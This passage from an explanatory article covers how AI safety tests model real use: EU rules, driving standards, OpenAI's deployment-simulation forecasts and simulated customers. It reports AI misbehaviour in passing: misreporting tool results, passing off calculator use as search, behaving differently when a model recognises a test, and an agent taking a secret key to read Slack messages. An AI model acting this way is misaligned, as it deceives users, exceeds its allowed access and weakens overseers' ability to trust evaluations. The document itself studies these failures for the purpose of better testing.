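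According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending articles, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of the area they are used in, and on August 2, 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. A system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

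One rule about foreseeable misuse already applies. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it.

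This rule specifies which hostile users the provider must consider much more precisely than Article 9 does. The Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. A user who rewords a refused request is therefore part of the environment, but one who retrains the model on new images probably is not, because that would be a significant technical modification. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so it can hardly leave a reported method out of the next test as too unlikely.

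The provider's stated purpose can also affect whether a system is high-risk. AI built into a product can fall into that category by having a safety function, and according to the preamble, the provider determines whether the system has that purpose. But under the amended Act, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if the provider describes it as a convenience feature.

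### General-purpose models and the Commission's own tests

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind the major chatbots, have separate rules. Their providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic" risks to the EU as a whole.

Under the Code, signatory companies should test a model with tools and supporting software equivalent to those it will have in its expected use. They should also try to draw out dangerous abilities with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers would have. The results should be a reasonable guide to the model's behavior outside the test. But each company writes its own risk scenarios, so it decides what the expected use is and who the relevant attackers are.

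Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Since the company appoints the evaluators, their independence depends partly on what it lets them see and how much time it gives them.

The European Commission has had the power to run its own tests since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the AI Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting access to the model, the office can question the provider about its internal testing, which would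 be a natural time to ask where the test scenarios came from.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission specifies the access it needs and the deadline, and can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Access may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the provider's own employees can reach. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it.

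The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluators' privacy and keeps the environment model from the provider. A provider that could read the test prompts would learn which situations the Commission considers plausible and could prepare for them.

If the Commission brings in outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas under the Code it appoints its own evaluators.

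The regulation's examples of access do not include records of users' conversations, although employee-level access might cover them. Without these records, the Commission could choose its own scenarios but would have to estimate how often each one occurs. Article 92 also concerns the model, while much of an agent's environment belongs to the company that deploys the agent. The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this by putting the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. The office can order access to those systems, but generally not to a refund agent that a shop builds on another company's model.

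### Who fills in the numbers for driving

Carmakers and regulators faced this question earlier. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the assumptions about other road users that an automated car's safety calculations should include. These include how hard the car ahead may brake, how fast a neighboring car may move sideways and how long other road users take to respond. The standard does not give values for these assumptions, so the developer sets them unless a regulator does.

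The values make a large difference. Suppose two cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (90 km/h), and the automated car behind needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared. If its developer assumes the car ahead will never brake harder than that, the safe gap is the distance covered in half a second, or 12.5 meters. If the developer assumes the car ahead may brake at 8 meters per second squared, the safe gap is about 25.5 meters. Both developers could say they had made the assumption IEEE 2846 asks for.

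Governments adopted UN Regulation 157 in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Where the regulation has no specific requirement, the system has to handle a risk of collision at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An appendix describes that driver numerically as guidance. When another car cuts in, the driver notices once that car has drifted 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches its full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, after a further 0.6 seconds. Several of these values come from Japanese research.

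Those numbers determine which collisions count as preventable. If the car cutting in is 10 meters per second slower and holds its speed, the careful driver needs a gap of about 21 meters when he notices it. A collision that starts from a gap of 19 meters would therefore count as unpreventable. If the negotiators had settled on a driver who starts braking a quarter of a second sooner, he would need only about 18.5 meters, and the same collision would count against the automated car.

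Governments therefore supplied the numbers for this maneuver, so a manufacturer can't improve its results by assuming slower human drivers. Governments also kept some control over the tests. The technical service, an organization that a national authority designates to run them, selects the specific parameters for each test and records them so that others can repeat it.

The regulation also provides for people who are where they shouldn't be. It originally allowed the system to operate only on roads closed to pedestrians, but still required the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian walking across at up to 5 km/h. Uber's designers had made no such provision in Tempe, on a road where pedestrians appeared every day.

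This approach is harder to apply once a car has to drive everywhere. A few numbers can describe a motorway cut-in, but a city street has cyclists, delivery vans, roadworks and children. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft keeps the careful and competent driver as a benchmark but relies heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer writes and the authorities examine. The manufacturer describes where the car will operate and which scenarios it may meet there, and so sets many of the numbers itself.

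## Can records of past use supply the environment model?

A carmaker writing a safety case has to work out which situations its cars will meet, whereas a company with a widely used chatbot can randomly sample its users' past conversations and use the sample as the assumed distribution. The company still decides which records to sample from, and anything missing from those records has a probability of zero in that distribution.

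Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, call this approach deployment simulation. Their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), gives the fullest account of it.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased AI model

The method has six steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent production traffic, after software has removed names and other identifying details.
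2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything later. The result is a conversation prefix.
3. The unreleased AI model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
5. A grader, which is another AI model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every tracked misbehavior. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
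6. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new AI model and compares the rates.

The last step makes the environment model checkable, because customers' later experience can show that a forecast of 16 violations per 100,000 replies was wrong. A benchmark score of 80% can't be checked this way because it predicts nothing definite about customers.

The simulation stops after one reply, and everything before that reply comes from a conversation with the older AI model. So it can't show how the user would have reacted, or how the conversation would have gone if the new AI model had written every reply. A refund agent that makes a small mistake in its first message and builds on it in the next three might look fine in this simulation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their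 estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. These were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

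The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind but not entirely pre-release.

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier AI models misbehave. They looked first at cases where the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), and the usual tests in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism. No AI model had failed on any of the extremism prompts,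 so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, deployment simulation's advantage shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

The forecast rates also matched the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. The correlation is partly due to the large differences between categories. ChatGPT fabricates facts in hundreds of replies per 100,000 and produces extremist content in only a few, so even a crude forecast would put the categories in roughly the right order.

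The simplest forecast is that rates will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was closer to the truth than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is partly inevitable, because a forecast of no change can be accurate only where the rate changes little. Still, a developer mainly needs warning of large changes.

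Some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were these, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
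| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and according to a retrospective test, the automated audit would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the problem would almost disappear, but the problem tripled.

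Such misses were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The largest errors were roughly ten times that size.

### Unrealistic replays and changing users

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because the new AI model's users bring different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from both its own users and GPT-5.2's users.

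Suppose a misbehavior occurs in 40 of every 100,000 of the new AI model's replies in real use. Replaying the model on its own users' conversations gives a rate of 20 per 100,000. The users are the right ones, so the rate must have halved because the replay is unrealistic. Replaying the model on conversations from the older AI model's users gives 25, and the increase from 20 to 25 comes from the change of users. The forecast of 25 is too low by a factor of 1.6. This is smaller than the factor of 2 from the replay alone because the two errors partly cancel.

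In the study, unrealistic replays caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect replays, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the replays were unrealistic mainly because the software used for them differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

Conversations from one release were a fairly good guide to conversations with the next, which is encouraging for the use of records. But the releases were only months apart and offered users similar things. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what an AI model can do. If a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, for example, people will start conversations unlike any in last month's records. Rates also varied considerably from week to week within a single release, so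 the newest records are probably the best to use.

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new AI models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the estimates experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It also suggests that removing personal details may have caused false alarms about fabricated facts, presumably because a reply about someone whose name has been removed can look invented.

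OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that by June the median error from unrealistic replays was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehavior. OpenAI now compares a replay of the new AI model with a replay of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel. This works only if the replay distorts both by about the same factor. OpenAI also reported that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the procedure too much since making them. A forecast loses much of its value if nobody can check it, so a developer that improves its procedure should keep the old version running long enough to score the old predictions.

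### Who is missing from the records

The main study covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its AI models. Williams and colleagues also excluded:

- Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want to keep
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's AI models
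- conversations with attached files

They excluded attachments for technical reasons, and the GPT-5.6 forecasts also left out conversations that combined text with other media.

None of these groups is likely to be a random sample of users. People may choose a temporary chat for a medical worry, a legal problem or something they know they shouldn't ask, so the records could understate failures involving self-harm or crime. A lawyer with confidential documents has good reason to opt out. Without attachments, the study can't detect a model that misreads a contract or obeys an instruction hidden in a file. The online shop's refund agent would probably reach OpenAI's models through the API, so none of its customers would be in the sample.

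The check after release can't reveal these gaps because it uses the same exclusions. Suppose a failure occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies in the included traffic and 100 of every 100,000 in the excluded traffic, which makes up 30% of the total. The overall rate is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44 per 100,000. A perfect forecast for the included traffic would be 20 per 100,000, and the check would confirm it. The study's accuracy figures therefore apply only to the included traffic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

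A developer could reduce the problem without reading private conversations. It could publish the share of traffic that each exclusion removes, or ask some business customers for permission to replay their traffic.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even complete records contain few examples of rare events. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of one million is:

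1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A sample of 200,000, the size Williams and colleagues used for each of the three earlier releases, has about a 2% chance. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could measure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial testing for anything rarer.

With importance sampling, the developer could get below that limit by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions. Importance sampling can't help when the old conversations don't contain the trigger. People have no reason to paste a forged note from a supervisor into a chatbot that can't issue refunds, so the records of a shop's old question-answering bot would contain no such notes.

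Some failures will therefore be discovered only in use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes searching real conversations after release for signs that a user has noticed something wrong.

### AI models that recognize a test

An AI model may also be less likely to recognize a test built from records than one built from invented scenarios. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The test then measures behavior in an environment that users will never create.

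Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, which included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to provoke deception, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%. Their format often revealed that they were tests, for example when a question looked like an exam. Some of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

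An AI model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of conventional alignment tests. The replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure.

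Newer results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because that traffic came from a mixture of AI models, the comparison doesn't show how often Astra would suspect a test in real use. Still, the replay shows that an AI model can suspect a test even when the conversation is realistic, particularly when the replay also has to imitate tools.

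### Simulated tools built from recorded work

Replaying a chatbot's reply is safe because the reply is only text. An unreleased agent replayed on live systems might delete files or send private data to a stranger, which is the kind of harm the test is supposed to predict. But a replay without tools would leave out most of what an agent does.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and supplied the tool simulator with four kinds of help:

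- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of earlier commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation was produced without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when all four kinds were used.

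A made-up account balance can look realistic enough to fool a judge and still lead an agent to a different decision than the true balance would have. The original run also helps less when the new agent takes a different route, which is where new failures are likely. Comparing simulated failure rates with real ones gives better evidence of accuracy. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, most rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. A later replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees.

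In GPT-6 Astra's replay of 54,218 tasks, a monitoring program flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's greater suspicion that it was being tested doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the gap was slightly larger among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such suspicion. But the tasks all came from OpenAI's staff, and the replay included only tasks whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a guide to risks inside the company.

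### Public chats as a substitute

Outsiders need another source of real conversations unless a developer gives them access to its records. One such source is WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. The chats come from people who were given free access to ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models if they agreed to the release of their anonymized conversations.

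Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent records. The forecasts were right about which of two AI models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is surprisingly good for chats two to three years old, but too low to reliably tell which model misbehaves more when the two are close.

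The errors were largest for the kinds of work that people have since started giving to AI models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories, such as misreporting completed work, as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for that number, because the average error across all misalignment categories was only 3.6 times. Still, it makes sense that the agent-related errors were larger, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

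Outsiders also usually can't see an AI model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. In the main study, the average error for misalignment categories was 2.5 times with that reasoning and 3.1 times without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Public chats can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 AI models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke dangerous behavior. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though one environment model consisted of old everyday chats and the other of deliberately hostile scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both may mostly measure ordinary failings, such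 as agreeing to too much, in which case the rankings provide little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior.

An outsider can therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate how common ordinary chatbot failures are. But only OpenAI could measure the error in those estimates, because the check required its private records. We won't know whether the error margins are the same for another developer's chatbot until that developer makes a similar comparison.

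### How Nubank screens its agents

Records can also shape simulated users, either as training data for a language model or by showing it what real customers ask and how they write. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, takes the second approach for a customer-service agent in Brazil that helps with bank cards. A commercial simulator called Snowglobe plays the customers and makes up the responses of the bank's tools. Unlike a replay, Snowglobe lets the customer react to what the new agent says.

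The researchers took 8,000 real conversations with four successive versions of an earlier card-delivery agent, using half to set up the simulators and half to check the results. Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, and its failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. With only four versions, this agreement could easily be luck. A plainer simulator with the same kinds of background information did much worse and ranked the best version last, so good records evidently aren't enough if the simulator uses them badly.

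Nubank uses the simulation to decide which changes to try on real customers. For the successor agent, it simulated a baseline and four revisions and measured how often each one handed customers to a human unnecessarily. Three revisions did worse than the baseline. The fourth reduced the rate from 22.4% to 16.0%, and Nubank tried the new agent on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent, and a satisfaction score based on customer surveys was about 37 points higher. The simulation helped select a version that worked, but these gains don't measure the simulation's value, because the new agent also handled more kinds of request and nobody tried the rejected revisions on customers.

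The simulation doesn't run the bank's real systems, so it can't test delays, lasting changes to accounts or faults in the systems behind the tools. If the shop used the same approach, it could miss the double refund after a payment timeout, because the fault might lie in how the agent interacts with the real payment system.

The simulated customers were also much wordier than the real ones. The median real customer wrote 19 words per conversation, and the median simulated customer wrote 111. Nearly a quarter of real conversations contained only one message from the customer. Someone who writes 111 words will probably include details that a person typing 19 words on a phone leaves out, so a test with simulated customers could favor the wrong assistant of the two compared earlier.

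## How are simulated users built, and do they act like people?

Nubank's wordy simulated customers got their behavior from both the material the testers supplied and the tendencies of the language model that turned it into messages. The same is true in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), Sierra's original test of customer-service agents. The paper includes whole conversations along with the hidden instructions behind them, so readers can see which source each behavior came from.

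### A keyboard and a thermostat

In one of the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4 plays a customer named Yusuf Rossi, and the agent runs on GPT-4o. Each side starts with information the other can't see.

GPT-4 gets a short script with Yusuf's zip code, 19122, and the number of an order he has received. He wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Apple HomeKit for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a colored backlight, he will take one without a backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

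The agent gets the shop's policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. It must verify the customer's identity and get a clear yes before it changes anything. It can exchange items from an order only once, so it has to first find out every item the customer wants to exchange.

The conversation goes like this:

1. Yusuf gives his order number and says he would like to make a couple of exchanges.
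2. The agent asks for his email address. He isn't comfortable sharing it and offers his name and zip code instead, which the policy allows.
3. The agent asks what he wants to exchange. He describes only the keyboard.
4. The shop has no keyboard with every feature he wants. He chooses one without a backlight and confirms.
5. The agent exchanges the keyboard, which rules out any further exchange on that order.
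6. Yusuf brings up the thermostat. The tool returns an error, and the agent transfers him to a human.

A program then compares the final database with the one the task's author expects, in which a single exchange covers both items. The two databases differ, so the agent scores 0. In some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer asked for, such as a price, and the agent must pass both checks to score 1. The program doesn't check everything in the policy, so an agent that made the right exchange without waiting for the customer to confirm would pass.

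### What the script decides and what the language model adds

In the script, Yusuf knows his order number, wants two specific things and has a fallback ready. Yao and colleagues wrote every script so that the policy allows only one correct outcome. They tested drafts with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and reworded them until they found no ambiguity. Having a single correct outcome makes automatic grading possible, but it leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want or would be happy with either of two keyboards.

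The script didn't include an email address, so GPT-4 had to improvise and portrayed Yusuf as protective of his privacy. In another task whose script also lacked an email address, it invented one for a customer named Mei Kovacs, and the agent searched for an account that didn't exist.

GPT-4 also waited to bring up the thermostat until the keyboard was settled, although the script said to handle everything at once. If it had named both items together, the agent might well have passed. Yao and colleagues fairly blame the agent, because the policy covers this situation and Yusuf had mentioned a couple of exchanges. Still, the test exposed the mistake only because GPT-4 happened to raise one item at a time. Its replies are partly random, so it could play Yusuf differently in the next run.

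Some scripts also set a mood, which language models express in different ways. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a script described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B typed stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. Removing mood instructions from the retail tasks raised the agent's average success rate from 61.4% to 68.4%. A simulated user can therefore make a test harder in ways that have little to do with real customers.

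### A customer with a phone to fix

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain. Unlike Yusuf, who could only talk, the simulated user in this domain also has a simulated phone, with 30 tools for reading and changing its settings. The agent can look up the customer's account but can't operate the phone.

In one task, a simulated user has had no phone service for hours because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks the user to check airplane mode and the signal. The user calls a tool that reports both faults, but tells the agent only about airplane mode and the missing signal. At the agent's request, the user turns airplane mode off, but there is still no service. The agent then asks about the SIM card and tells the user to reinsert it, and the signal returns. The program checks the state of the phone, so it doesn't matter whether the user claims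 to be satisfied.

Guiding a customer accounts for much of the difficulty. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to tell the customer how to operate the phone than when it could operate the phone itself.

The simulated user also made fewer mistakes when it had a phone to report on. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for such mistakes.

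| Domain | Conversations with a mistake by the simulated user | Conversations in which a mistake made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

These figures mostly measure how well simulated users follow their written instructions, and a simulated user can follow them perfectly without resembling any real customer. In τ²-bench, the simulated user is instructed to use the phone only when the agent asks, do one thing at a time, and wait for questions before giving information. Many real customers have already restarted the phone and changed a setting they can't remember by the time they call.

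### 451 people in the customer's role

To measure how closely simulated users match people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 participants play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks from the airline and retail domains. Three separate groups of participants covered all the tasks. Each participant read a script, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey about it. The researchers also had 31 AI models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

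They summarize the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four of these cover behavior: communication style, how the user gives out information, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Each behavior score averages several measurements, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If M is the figure for a simulated user and H is the figure for people, the score for one measurement is:

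100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two figures are identical. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

For the fifth score, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measure the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulated user and its success rate with people. An average gap of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The sixth score measures how closely the AI model's survey answers match the participants' answers about the same conversations.

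| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

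The score for people, 92.7, comes from comparing the groups of participants with one another, so it is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models.

A high index doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks near the bottom, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people only about as much as the rates differed between groups of people. That could be partly luck, because a simulated user can produce the right number of failures but on the wrong tasks. A shop that mainly wants to know how often its agent will fail should still look at the success-rate score before the index.

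### Where the simulated users differed

The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of the participants' messages.

The simulated users also gave information too early. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed only a name and a zip code, later tried a user ID, and wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three messages, while the participant needed eight.

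People rarely expressed uncertainty, but some AI models simulating them exaggerated it. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did. In a task about exchanging a luggage set, the human participant asked once whether the exchange was possible, while GPT-4o wrote that it wondered whether it was cursed with bad luck and was crossing its fingers.

The simulated users seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation, and the human participant repeatedly told it so in a few blunt words. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologized for not knowing the right reservation, then told the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just described as a different trip.

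The evidence for this last difference is weaker than for the others because Zhou and colleagues counted emotional words, accusations and changes of plan across all messages, not only those that followed a mistake. *ConvApparel*, by Meshi, Balog and colleagues, has a better design for this purpose. It includes people's conversations with both a good shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one, so a tester can check whether a simulated user gets as annoyed with the bad one as people did.

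### An easier test

These differences remove much of the work of customer service. The agent doesn't have to ask for a detail the customer has already supplied, or recover from a mistake the customer politely ignores. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose AI models, up to 77.8% of the time. A shop relying on the easiest simulated customer would therefore expect the agent to fail about 22% of the time, when it would fail about 36% of the time with people.

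The survey answers were also too favorable. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than the participants did, on a scale that spans only two points. A company shouldn't use such ratings to predict customer satisfaction.

More capable AI models didn't reliably score higher. Within the GPT family, newer models tended to do better, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 62.1 and GPT-5.1 at 73.5. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku. One likely reason is that developers train these models to be good assistants, which write clearly, supply everything relevant and stay polite. Stronger models have come out since the study, but the Claude and Gemini results give little reason to expect an improvement from general ability alone.

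### How far to trust the comparison

The participants were crowd workers playing assigned customer roles. They had no money at stake in the refund, and the script, with any order number it contained, stayed on the screen beside the chat. Someone who has really lost a suitcase might be angrier, or might search harder for the receipt. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% of those asked had English as their main language. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in India, Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States.

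Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations, partly on whether the participant had followed the script, and kept only those it approved. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If it tended to reject the messiest ones, real customers differ from simulated users even more than the study suggests.

All the human data come from people's conversations with one agent. The researchers repeated the simulations with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five of the simulated users, and the ranking stayed largely the same. However, they didn't have people talk to the new agent.

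The study also used some of τ-bench's faulty tasks. *J-tau* (2026), which describes a Japanese version of the test, reports that revisions still haven't removed all the faulty tasks. People and simulated users faced the same faulty tasks, so the gap between their success rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

The participants often disagreed with the database check about what counted as success. Of the conversations that failed the check, they considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check must be wrong in some of these cases, but customers aren't perfect judges either. A customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids will probably call the conversation a success.

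### Asking for realism

The easiest fix is to instruct the language model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measurement | People | Standard prompt | Realism prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
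| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Index | 92.7 (all 165 tasks) | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information improved, but the simulated user now showed too much uncertainty, and the index fell. The gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulated user also grew, from 18 to 29 percentage points. Correcting one behavior can evidently make another worse, though this test used only one prompt and one AI model, and a better prompt might work.

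### Training an AI model to be the user

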